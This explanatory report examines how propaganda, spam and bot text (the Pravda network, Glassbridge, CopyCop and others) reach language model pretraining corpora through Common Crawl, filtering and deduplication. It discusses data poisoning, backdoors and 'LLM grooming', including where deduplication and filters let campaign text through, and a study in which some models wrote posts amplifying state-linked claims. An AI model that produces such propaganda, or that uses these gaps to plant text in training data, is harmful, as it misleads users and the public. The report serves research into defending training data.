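# Propaganda, Spam and Bot Text in Language Model Pretraining Data

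## What coordinated inauthentic content is and how web text becomes training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities from text that developers collect from the web. Some of that text comes from government campaigns, spam sites and fake social media accounts. Its writers mostly wanted to sway readers or rank higher in search results, and some were at work before chatbots existed. A model trained on their text may still repeat its wording or lean towards its claims.

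In March 2023, around the time of US President Joe Biden's second Summit for Democracy, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN issued an English press release about a documentary it had made for the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War. The places where paid press releases circulate include a set of websites that Google's threat analysts call Glassbridge, run by interconnected Chinese public relations firms that distribute disguised state media content. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies many training datasets, holds readable copies of press releases from those sites. When researchers gave the opening of the CGTN release to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, it produced the rest almost word for word. The case comes from *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published in April 2026.

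A government's promotional text did get from the web into Llama's parameters, but part of this chain is inference. The release also ran on PR Newswire, a commercial wire service, so Llama may have trained on an openly published copy. Outsiders cannot inspect Meta's training data to find out.

### Coordination and deception

Coordinated inauthentic content is text from accounts or sites that act together while hiding who runs them or posing as independent. The idea goes back to Facebook, which removed 32 pages and accounts in July 2018 and explained that it did not want people creating networks of accounts to mislead others "about who they are, or what they're doing" (Facebook, 2018). *Hoodwinked* (2020), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, defines the policy's two terms. "Inauthentic" activity is covert and deliberately misleading, and "coordinated"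 activity involves several accounts, pages or groups working together.

EU DisinfoLab (2021), a Brussels research group, notes that the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" spares a platform from having to judge whether content is true or false. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* reports that Facebook had a practical reason for leaving truth out of the definition: deceptive campaigns reuse real people's posts to build an audience, and real people unwittingly share memes that a campaign made. The same sentence can therefore be sincere on one account and part of an operation on another.

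Meta, Facebook's parent company, now uses the term more narrowly. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, reserves it for "particularly sophisticated" deception in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection. This definition suits a platform deciding whom to ban and how severely, but the older, broader one is more useful for training data, because a crawler picks up text from a clumsy spam network (a group of sites or accounts that mass-publishes text for money or search ranking) as readily as text from an intelligence service.

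Even so, the definition has no sharp boundary. The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), calls coordination and authenticity "matters of degree". Five cases show where the definition applies.

A covert news network is a clear example of coordinated inauthentic content. Ten sites with the same hidden owner publish the same articles under different names. Their output would count even if every article were accurate, because the sites coordinate and deceive readers about the source.

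Text from an openly state-owned outlet is not coordinated inauthentic content, even when it is false, because the outlet does not hide who owns it. In January 2023, for example, the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article that advanced a Kremlin falsehood about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories. DFRLab found at least 17 captures of it in Common Crawl from that year, and Llama 3.1 405B Base completed this article, too, nearly verbatim, so the model had evidently memorized it. A copy of the article would count as coordinated inauthentic content if it appeared on a site that belonged to a covert network and posed as a local newspaper.

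China's newspapers fall in between. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* documents "scripted propaganda": articles that the government writes and that party and commercial newspapers must reprint with light changes. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, count thousands of articles whose script ran in at least thirty newspapers on a single day. A reader who assumes that each newspaper wrote its own version is mistaken about the source. But several of the passages that Waight and colleagues print carry the dateline of Xinhua, the state news agency, so an attentive reader could tell where they came from. Their dataset also includes articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app made to distribute officially approved material. They call the combination state-coordinated media, meaning news text that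 a government scripts or curates, openly or not. Their figures therefore cover more than covert content.

A troll account run by a person may involve no software. It counts as coordinated inauthentic content if it belongs to a troll farm, where each staff member runs several invented personas, but not if one person runs a single false persona for fun, because that is deceptive but uncoordinated. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which a campaign app sends real, verified citizens AI-written posts to publish under their own names. The audience is misled only about the source and independence of the opinions, which is enough to meet the definition above, though probably not Meta's.

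A weather bot that is clearly labeled as a bot is an automated account, meaning that software makes its posts. It deceives nobody, and neither would a thousand such bots covering a thousand towns. A perfect bot detector would flag all of them but miss a troll farm where people write the posts.

### From web page to model

A corpus is the crawled and filtered text that a developer trains a model on. CulturaX, the public corpus that Waight and colleagues searched, is derived from Common Crawl and contains 6.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A page in Common Crawl may not end up in a particular corpus, because developers remove duplicates and discard pages that seem low-quality.

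Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of one exercise repeated over the whole corpus: predict the next token. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training tries to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that really came next. Each step adjusts the model's parameters so that the actual continuation becomes a little more probable. Over many texts this produces grammar, facts and attitudes, and for some passages, especially ones that recur, it produces memorization, the ability to continue the original nearly word for word.

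The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. This is why DFRLab could supply the start of an article and let the model generate the rest. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually by training it on example conversations and on judgements of which answers are better. An assistant may not reproduce an article that its base model would have completed, so its failure to do so is only weak evidence that the article was absent from the training data.

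Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages when they answer and put the text into the prompt. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer who finds a propaganda site among the results can block it the same day. Harmful content in the parameters is harder to remove, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary post-training removed much of the effect of planted text, and more of it in larger models. DFRLab's view that only a full retraining removes such content is therefore somewhat too pessimistic. The two routes also require different evidence. A chatbot's link to a Kremlin site is evidence of what its search tool found, perhaps because reputable outlets had written nothing on the question, but not of what was in its training corpus.

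### Poisoning with and without intent

Data poisoning means putting text into training data to change how a model behaves. Graf and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. Some want to reach people by getting the model to produce particular claims or recommendations. Others want to damage the model itself, for instance by making it answer a certain phrase with nonsense. Such a response is a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

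LLM grooming is publishing text in bulk to influence what language models say. Danet (2025), in *LLM Grooming*, contrasts it with classical poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a developer's curated dataset. A groomer floods public sources with text and relies on others to collect it. Danet also includes influencing models through retrieval, so grooming can succeed without affecting a model's training. DFRLab thinks the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, is almost certainly an attempt at LLM grooming.

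Unintentional poisoning is a change in a model caused by deceptive text that was not meant to influence its training. Waight and colleagues describe a similar effect when they call the influence of state media similar to data poisoning but add that it "does not necessarily require intent". The term does not cover deceptive text that sits in a corpus without changing the model. It also excludes open state media, which is not deceptive about its source, even where it shifts a model in the same way.

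The intentions of the producer who publishes a text and the developer who trains a model on it both matter, and they are easy to confuse. The producer may want to reach readers, raise search rankings, earn advertising money or influence models. In poisoning cases, the developer wants a large amount of usable text and ingests the producer's work unknowingly. Waight and colleagues treat direct control of the model, in which a developer slants it on purpose or a government requires the developer to do so, as a separate kind of influence.

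The loss above depends only on the tokens and the model's current parameters. Two identical articles therefore produce the same adjustment at the same point in training, even if a ministry wrote one to reach newspaper readers and a saboteur wrote the other to reach a model. The adjustment could differ only if the developer had attached different labels to them, which a developer who does not know where the text came from cannot do.

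Intent affects what people write and where they put it. Text for human readers has to pass as news or conversation, but someone writing for a model can choose a format that suits training, such as the question-and-answer pairs, averaging 37.5 words, that Graf and colleagues inserted into simulated web comments. A saboteur can also repeat a single claim, while a propaganda outlet has to cover the day's news. States can still produce similarly repetitive text without considering AI, for example when a ministry wants every newspaper to use the same words. Waight and colleagues hypothesise that an institution's influence on models is strongest when it produces a lot of one kind of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country.

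Campaigns also differ in how easily crawlers can collect their text. According to heise online's *Poisoning training data*, the Pravda sites cater to crawlers more than to human visitors. Glassbridge's news pages, unlike its press releases, load their text only after a browser runs the page's script, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the articles, and DFRLab could not extract any of the articles from Llama. Spam that chases search rankings is probably easier to collect than Glassbridge's news pages, since its makers already need software to be able to read it.

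### What a model "believes"

Whether planted text has changed a model depends on what counts as a change. Model belief is shorthand for what a model asserts or favours consistently across differently worded prompts. Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) find it useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, in that inferred beliefs help to predict their outputs. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) more cautiously describes the probability a model gives to a token in context as a learned statistical association, and considers it philosophically contentious to call this a belief. The shorthand is compatible with both views because it refers only to measurable behaviour.

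The most direct measurement is to question the chatbots themselves. Waight and colleagues asked chatbots the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers so that raters could not tell which language each came from, and had them pick the answer more favourable to China's government. This method works on commercial models and comes close to testing what users see. However, it mixes the effects of pretraining with those of post-training and, where a chatbot searches the web, of retrieval. Answers also vary by chance. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 audit, repeated its prompts across several instances of four chatbots and compared the answers from each chatbot's instances. For three of the chatbots, the answers differed on whether they supported a false claim in 3–4% of comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they differed in 17%, so a single answer is weak evidence.

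Researchers who can read a model's probabilities have a finer instrument. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, define belief as a preference between a true answer $y^+$ and a false one $y^-$ to a prompt $x$, and measure it as

$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x).$$

One of their questions is which animal runs the fastest, with "cheetah" against "tiger". If a model gives these answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.03, their log-probabilities differ by $\ln 20$, or about 3. If further training reduced that difference to 0.5, the model would still answer "cheetah" most of the time, so the measure would show a shift that was barely visible in the answers. A negative value means that the model gives the falsehood a higher probability. The measure's weakness is that longer answers tend to score lower, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens.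 Churina and colleagues largely avoid this problem because few of their answers are longer than one token. Graf and colleagues avoid most of it by comparing completions that are identical except for swapped names, such as Boeing and Airbus.

Neither method is enough if it uses only one wording of a question. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, credits a model with a belief only when its answers to related questions agree, and finds that larger models pass such checks more often. Churina and colleagues trained a model on false statements and compared its answers before and after. Before training, it answered "puck" in every format when asked what hockey players hit back and forth. Afterwards, it answered "ball" to the direct question and in a true/false version, but it often broke the format when the prompt required a yes or no or a fixed data format. The training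 had changed the model's ability to follow instructions as well as its answers.

The shifts that Churina and colleagues produced carried over only imperfectly into translation, and when Waight and colleagues trained a model on Chinese state-scripted news, the effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. A model's answers can be more favourable to a government in one language than in another, so any claim about how favourable they are has to specify the language of the question.

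## How much of it is published, and by whom

The Pravda network is one of the most prolific producers of coordinated inauthentic content, and researchers have counted its output unusually closely. Its sites pose as news portals for particular countries, languages or public figures. VIGINUM, the French government agency that counters foreign online manipulation, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and attributed it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) confirmed the link from the earliest copies of the sites in the Internet Archive, which show the logo of an agency called Tiger Web. The logo is good evidence of who built the sites, though less so of who pays for them. The EU sanctioned the company and its founder, Yevgeni Shevchenko, in 2025.

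The Pravda network uses software to copy items from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translate them and post them around the clock. It writes almost nothing itself. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, from April 2025, counted 136,000 articles that mention the state news agency TASS as a source and 54,000 that mention RT. One French-language Telegram channel, @Vbachir, accounts for almost as many as RT. According to CEDMO's *Global Offensive*, which summarises a study by the think tank GLOBSEC, Telegram supplies up to 75% of the material. Much of the text therefore began as openly state-owned news or Telegram posts, and became coordinated inauthentic content when the network republished it on seemingly independent sites.

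On 3 February 2026, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels spread a short report from Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. They spread it mostly in French and English but also in nine other languages. The report said that Ukraine's president had phoned the Belgian prime minister and called the situation at the front catastrophic. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) concludes that it probably never happened.

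### Counting sites and articles

Estimates of the network's size differ partly because researchers count different things. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington research group, found 182 web addresses but counted only 97 distinct sites, because many of the addresses redirect to one another. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, gives 87 sites. DFRLab's 2026 figure is more than 150 websites in more than 80 languages, and Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* gives more than 200 websites. Redirects and older sites aimed at Russia and Ukraine probably explain more of the range than growth does.

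The most widely repeated figure for output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The group picked ten sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours. The site for Guinea-Bissau published 3 articles and the Serbian-language site 1,112, and the mean was 213.4. Scaling this up to 97 sites and a full year gives

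$$213.4 \times 97 \times 182.5 \approx 3.8 \text{ million}.$$

(The group's own total is a little lower because its two-day figure, 20,273, is the mean times 95 and not 97.)

Ten sites are too few for a reliable estimate because output varies so much between sites. The Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles in the sample, and without it the same calculation gives 2 million articles a year. The United States site, which was not in the random sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. Including it would have raised the estimate to about 9 million a year. The group mentions this site and warns that its own estimate is probably too low.

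Two months later, CheckFirst, a Finnish company that works with DFRLab, reverse-engineered the interface that delivers articles to the sites and directly counted more than 3.7 million articles, excluding some older and city-level sites for Ukraine. By November 2025, ISD put the total at more than 5.8 million. If both totals cover roughly the same sites, the network added 2.1 million articles in seven months, or 3.6 million a year. The American Sunlight Project's rate was therefore about right for 2025, though its sample could easily have made it very inaccurate.

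Later writers turned the rate into an annual count. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles, and other papers repeat this figure. It is almost certainly too high, because CheckFirst's total of 3.7 million covers the summer of 2023 to April 2025, and the early months of 2025 would account for about a million of those at the measured rate.

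These figures all count web addresses, not distinct texts. The American Sunlight Project often found identical articles on several sites, especially after most of the sites gained an English version. The number of different stories must be much smaller than 5.8 million, and that number matters for training because developers remove duplicates.

### Volume, readership and share of the web

Hardly anyone visits the sites. The US site received 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each, according to the traffic estimates that the American Sunlight Project used. At the publishing rate measured in January, the site would publish more than fifty articles for every visit. The network's Telegram channels had a median of eight subscribers.

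These figures exclude people who see the material elsewhere. ISD found 919 outside sites that linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. It examined one page from each of the 303 that published in English, and 81% treated the article as credible. Some belonged to large outlets such as *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. Almost four-fifths of those were in Russian or Ukrainian, and most pointed to an early Crimean site, so the count is weak evidence of the newer portals' reach.

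The network's share of the web is small, but its share of the text on a narrow subject can be far higher. Each monthly release of Common Crawl holds roughly 2 billion pages. Even if one release included every article that the Pravda network had published by late 2025, they would make up about 0.3% of it. Ukraine's Center for Strategic Communications, a government body, reported in 2026 that channels of Russian information operations produce 63% of the foreign content about Ukraine. Ukraine is a party to the war, and DFRLab relays the figure without a method, so the exact number deserves little weight. Still, a network with a tiny share of the web could plausibly supply much of the text on a rumour that nobody else has written about.

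### Other state campaigns

Doppelgänger is a Russian campaign that began in 2022 and imitates the websites of real newspapers. Euromaidan Press' *Former Florida cop turned Kremlin operative, spreading Russian propaganda* lists some of its messages, including the claims that sanctions on Russia do not work and that Ukrainian refugees burden Europe. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's domains and named the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm, among its operators. The department's evidence included the firm's planning documents.

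Google had barred more than a thousand Glassbridge sites from Google News and its Discover feed by the time its analysts publicly attributed Glassbridge to public relations firms in 2024. That figure counts only the sites Google barred and doesn't show how many articles they published. The sites stayed on the open web, where a crawler could still reach them.

Another Russian operation, CopyCop or Storm-1516, uses language models to write for invented news outlets. It launched more than 200 new sites in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Register* (2025), which relays findings from the security company Recorded Future. It invents far more stories than the Pravda network, which mostly repeats them. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) reports that covert Russian operations overtook official state media that year as the largest source of the false claims about the war recorded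 by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Such a tally counts each claim once, however many pages it appears on.

*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files leaked from the Social Design Agency, which planned Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks in several countries. The German plan alone called for about 200,000 web pages, according to a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). That figure is a goal, so it should not be included in any total of published text. In Armenia, the agency built at least three sites before the hosting company blocked them.

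*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest count. Its monitoring system collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. For comparison, the Pravda network would publish about 70,000 articles a week at a rate of 3.6 million a year. But the million includes more than coordinated inauthentic content, since it also covers openly state-owned media and diplomats' social media posts, and much of the total is harmless. It also leaves out every account that nobody has yet tied to a state.

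### Commercial publishers and fake accounts

Some of the supply comes from companies that publish for anyone who pays. The Glassbridge sites carry advertisers' press releases alongside Chinese state media content, so one network can spread both propaganda and commercial spam. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm set up while working for the Israeli government. The institute published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, none with a named author. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) reports that AI wrote the institute's essays and that they were meant to be picked up by chatbots.

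The number of sites is a poor measure of how much text this sort of spam contains. The Pravda sites in the American Sunlight Project's sample differed by a factor of 370 in how much they published over the same length of time, and sites in a software-generated spam network can vary just as widely. Page counts can also mislead, because a template that changes only a town's name can yield thousands of pages with almost no new text. An estimate for training purposes would need to count the tokens left after deduplication.

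Fake social media accounts are harder to count, because outsiders mostly see the ones that somebody has exposed. CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* reports that one Russian operation, exposed in July 2024, used AI to help create over 1,000 fake American profiles. That figure doesn't show how many similar operations went unnoticed or how much each profile posted.

A platform's takedown figures cover many more accounts, but they depend on the platform's effort as well as on the number of fakes. A platform would report 2 million removals if it caught a fifth of 10 million fake accounts or half of 4 million. A rise from one year to the next could mean more fakes, better detection or a stricter rule. Many of the removed accounts may also never have posted, if the platform blocked them soon after registration.

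The American Sunlight Project found links from the Pravda network's sites to 41 accounts on X. Twelve still worked, with 18 to 57 followers each, and the other 29 were suspended or otherwise disabled. If X had done nothing, its takedown count for this network would have been zero, but 41 accounts would have been live instead of 12. Takedowns also don't remove posts from datasets that already contain them.

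Estimates based on bot detectors depend less on enforcement, but they are subject to the detectors' errors and measure automation rather than deception.

### Is the Pravda network aimed at models?

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for what it thinks the Pravda network may be doing. It notes that the sites are hard for people to use, with no search function, scrolling that sometimes fails, and overlapping pictures. Machine translation leaves errors such as "BRIKS" for BRICS. The managers do little to attract readers, yet they optimise the sites for search engines and copy the same articles across dozens of addresses. Elsewhere, Russian propagandists have spent heavily to reach people. The project concludes that the sites are most likely aimed at search engine crawlers and the scrapers that collect text for training.

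DFRLab is more confident, saying the network is "almost certainly" intended to shape the answers of certain models. DFRLab also notes that the main site publishes a sitemap, a file that lists its pages so that crawlers can find them quickly. This is evidence that the operators want the site to be crawled, but people also publish sitemaps so that their sites appear in Google.

The American Sunlight Project dates the network's creation to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, but this timing is weaker evidence than it seems that the network was built to target chatbots. DFRLab and ISD trace the wider operation back to 2014, and an early version already consisted of sites that aggregated pro-Kremlin news. The newer portals expanded a method several years older than those chatbots.

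The American Sunlight Project lists two other possible explanations for the volume, and stresses that both are compatible with grooming. The network may want to saturate the web so that journalists and Wikipedia editors come across its articles, or it may want people to see the same claims in several places, since repetition makes a statement seem truer. ISD found 919 sites that link to the network, so saturation works to some extent, whether or not anyone planned it.

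Sanctions provide another motive. Four days before DFRLab made its "almost certainly" claim, its researchers described the network as a way for Russian outlets under EU restrictions to reach audiences abroad. RT, RIA Novosti and Lenta are among the network's five main sources. The operators launched many new sites in April 2024, ahead of the European Parliament elections. That timing fits an attempt to reach voters, directly or through search results, better than an attempt to alter models that might not train on the text for months. The surges in posting around elections are weaker evidence of this, because software that copies the news will publish more whenever its sources do.

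Supporters of the grooming theory often quote John Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who makes propaganda in Moscow. He boasted that his websites had "infected approximately 35 per cent" of the world's AI, as the researcher Alena Radina, who doubts that grooming has had much success, notes in a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). But Dougan runs a different network, and his boast is poor evidence of results, though it shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists. The Social Design Agency's files are better evidence of intent, because they are internal planning papers that list influencing chatbots as an aim. However, they also concern another organisation, and DFRLab cites no comparable document from Tigerweb.

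Judging by the design of the Pravda sites, their operators probably care more about machines than about human visitors. It is unclear whether they had language models in mind or only search engines, and the evidence is too weak to say "almost certainly". Knowing which would help predict what they do next, because operators who wanted to get into training data would have reason to reword their articles instead of publishing identical copies, which developers can easily remove.

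### What generative AI has changed

The Pravda network's millions of articles come more from copying and machine translation than from AI that writes new text. Generative AI has made a bigger difference to operations that need original material, such as CopyCop's invented outlets or the Hanover Institute's reports. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* (Gilbert) describes a "content explosion" from one campaign, Operation Overload, but its output includes pictures, videos and QR codes, much of which would never enter a text corpus.

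A propagandist whose request is refused by one model can switch to another. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting claims from state-linked sources, without telling them where the claims came from. The share of responses that repeated the claim or made it worse ranged from 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The study did not measure how much propaganda people have published using these models.

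The change in variety may matter more for training data than the change in volume. Kunst and colleagues explain that large campaigns used to rely on templates, and that identical posts gave them away. A language model can now turn one instruction into thousands of differently worded messages, each fitted to the background and writing style of the person who will post it. Companies already sell this service. LogiVote, a platform that writes a unique comment for each user, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. A simple comparison of wording lets a developer reduce twenty copies of a Pravda article to one, but it would leave twenty paraphrases in the corpus.

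## How it passes from web pages and social platforms into a corpus

A campaign's article can affect pretraining only if a crawler saves it and the developer's filters keep it. Commercial developers reveal little about these steps. The most useful public account is *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an open model, which gives the number of documents left after most of the steps. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, dating from mid-2013 to December 2024. About 3.15 billion web documents, or 1.2%, reached the final pretraining mix. This percentage overstates how hard it is for a given text to get in, because the starting total included repeat copies of many pages.

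The institute did not check at any step who wrote a text, who paid for it or whether it was true. Its filters select text by form and wording, so they should stop more commercial spam than political propaganda. Other developers have also relied on Common Crawl. Its *About* page cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023, which found that at least 64% were trained on filtered Common Crawl data.

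### Finding and fetching pages

Common Crawl saves a sample of the web and rarely a whole site. Its crawler, CCBot, knows of more addresses than it can fetch, so it has to rank them. One score it uses is harmonic centrality, which for a site $v$ is

$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(v,u)},$$

where $d(v,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest path between $v$ and another site $u$. Suppose that a hundred spam sites all link to one another and that no other site links to them. Each scores 99, however many pages it has. A site with a single link from a portal that a million others link to scores about 500,000, because each of those million sites is two links away and adds a half. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* accordingly describes the measure as harder to game than PageRank, an older score that CCBot also uses and that spammers can inflate with artificial links. The links to the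 Pravda network from the 919 outside sites that ISD found have therefore probably done more to get its pages crawled than the links among its own sites.

A site can also give crawlers a sitemap, which is a list of its page addresses. Many sites have a file called robots.txt that states which pages crawlers may fetch and can link to a sitemap. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its crawler, CCBot, uses any sitemap it finds there. Sitemaps are a major source of addresses. For its August 2019 crawl, Common Crawl sampled a billion addresses from 20 million sitemaps and news feeds.

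The English-language Pravda site lists its sitemap in robots.txt, and DFRLab thinks this partly explains why Common Crawl holds so many of its pages. Common Crawl had 37 of them in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab suspects that the crawler had begun to rank the domain higher, which would be consistent with outside links playing a role. But the sitemap grew much faster than the archive, so most of the site's pages remained uncollected. The crawls behind Olmo 3 end in December 2024, so its corpus can contain hardly any pages from this site, while a corpus built from 2025 crawls could contain thousands.

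Site owners can also use robots.txt to keep crawlers out, and Common Crawl obeys it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, a category broader than coordinated campaigns. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In snapshots from September 2023 to May 2025, reputable publishers added restrictions quickly, while misinformation sites changed little.

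This difference could raise the misleading share of text on a subject even if propagandists publish nothing more. If 100 reputable sites and 10 misinformation sites each carried one article about the same event, and all the bars applied to the same crawler, it would collect 40 reputable articles and 9 misleading ones. The misleading share would double from 9% to 18%. The real effect on any one crawler is smaller, because the 60% includes sites that bar only other crawlers, and old captures stay in the archive. Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper which found that models lose almost no general knowledge when crawlers obey robots.txt, but that is weak evidence about a rumour that only a handful of outlets have covered. In an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Olmo 3's developers say they do not collect from sites that explicitly disallow it.

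CCBot saves the HTML that a server sends but doesn't run the page's scripts. The archived Glassbridge news pages contain no articles because the articles are loaded by scripts. The press releases on the same domains need no script, and Llama 3.1 405B Base could reproduce the phone numbers and addresses in some announcements from PR firms linked to the network. Glassbridge's web designers seem to have kept its articles out of Common Crawl by accident, while the Pravda network's operators made theirs easy to collect.

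Advertisements are lost at the same point. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million automatically sold ad slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and the researchers found no text ads. When they loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that runs scripts, most of the ads appeared inside separate frames that the host page cannot read, and no advertiser's wording reached the page's own text. So ads of this type probably don't enter corpora, even though people see them. Glassbridge's articles could, because a crawler that runs scripts would save them, and a commercial developer may well use one.

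### What the filters examine

The next step converts HTML into plain text. Olmo 3's developers used Resiliparse, a program that tries to keep a page's main content and drop menus, buttons and other standard parts. It uses the structure of the page and doesn't consider who wrote it. It can also discard clues that a human reader could use to identify the page's owner. Logos are lost in the conversion to text, and Resiliparse may remove a footer that names the owner.

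The documents then passed through the stages below.

| Stage | What decides whether a document stays | Web documents left (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from Common Crawl | | 252.6 |
| Rules and language filter | Web address, length, symbols, repetition, form of sentences, language | 38.7 |
| Exact deduplication | Whether another document has identical text | 12.8 |
| Near-deduplication | Shared sequences of words | 9.8 |
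| Removal of repeated passages | Long strings that recur in the collection | 9.7 |
| Quality and topic selection | Resemblance to sample texts, and how useful the topic is for benchmarks | 3.15 |

Simple rules do most of the filtering. Limits on length removed 40% of the original documents, tests for too many symbols or too few letters removed 22%, and tests for repetition within a document removed 13%. The block list of web addresses removed less than 1%. Its makers compiled it to catch spam and adult content, so a propaganda portal with an ordinary name would pass unless someone had added it to the list.

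Some of these rules probably remove some kinds of campaign text by chance. The developers dropped any document with fewer than five sentences, which must exclude many of the brief items that the Pravda network copies from Telegram. They also deleted lines with stock phrases such as "items in cart", and dropped pages that consisted of little else. This reduces shopping spam but doesn't affect machine-translated news reports, which have ordinary paragraphs and punctuation.

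The language filter is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a document is in English, and the developers kept documents that scored above 0.65. This keeps much of the Pravda network's output out of an English corpus, because the network publishes in dozens of languages, but a multilingual corpus such as CulturaX lacks that protection. The share of data a filter removes depends heavily on what ran before it. This filter removed only 2.4% of the original pool because it ran late, probably after rules designed for English had eliminated most other languages. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's first corpus, for which the language filter ran near the start and removed 61.7% of the data by size.

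Olmo 3's developers trained their quality classifier to distinguish chatbot conversations and ELI5, a set of questions with plain-language answers, from a sample of general web text. A high score therefore means only that a page reads like a helpful explanation, whether or not the explanation is correct. Soldaini and colleagues, who avoided such classifiers in the first Dolma corpus, object to the term "quality filter" because the criteria behind these filters are "inherently ideological".

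The developers applied the scores separately within 24 topics and discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of each, so an article about politics was compared only with other political pages. They repeated the best 5% of a topic up to seven times, so one well-written page from a front organisation could carry more weight in training than several clumsy ones. However, they chose each topic's share by training small models on different mixes and comparing their benchmark results. This greatly raised the share of science and software, which presumably left less room for political news of every kind.

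### What deduplication does to mass publication

Because the Pravda network publishes so many copies, deduplication should remove more of its text than any other step. Exact deduplication computes a short code from each document's text and keeps one document per code. In Olmo 3, it covered the whole collection and removed two-thirds of what remained after the rule-based filters. If a hundred sites run an article and the extracted text is identical, one copy remains.

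Copies often differ slightly, for instance in a site's header or footer. For these the developers compared the sets of short word sequences in two documents, $A$ and $B$, using the Jaccard similarity

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

and aimed to catch pairs that scored at least 0.80. Suppose two sites print the same article, which contains 400 distinct sequences, and each adds 40 of its own. The similarity is 400/480, or 0.83, so the pair counts as a duplicate. A translation shares almost no sequences with the original and counts as a new document.

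This near-deduplication was less thorough than it sounds. To save computing time, the developers divided the documents into 32 groups and searched for near-duplicates only within each group. *Olmo 3* does not explain how they assigned documents to groups. If they did so at random, the expected number of survivors from $n$ near-identical copies is

$$32\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{n}\right],$$

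which for 20 copies is 15. The later removal of repeated passages also ran group by group, so it would not have changed this much. Twenty truly identical copies shrink to one, but twenty copies with different footers might mostly remain.

Deduplication also does not distinguish the original from its copies. From each set of near-duplicates, the developers kept the one that Common Crawl had captured most recently. If a news agency's report and a covert site's copy of it fell into the same set, the copy would survive if CCBot had visited the covert site later. This hardly affects training, because the wording is nearly the same. But anyone who estimates a campaign's share of a corpus by counting its domains could get a figure that is too low or too high by an unknown amount.

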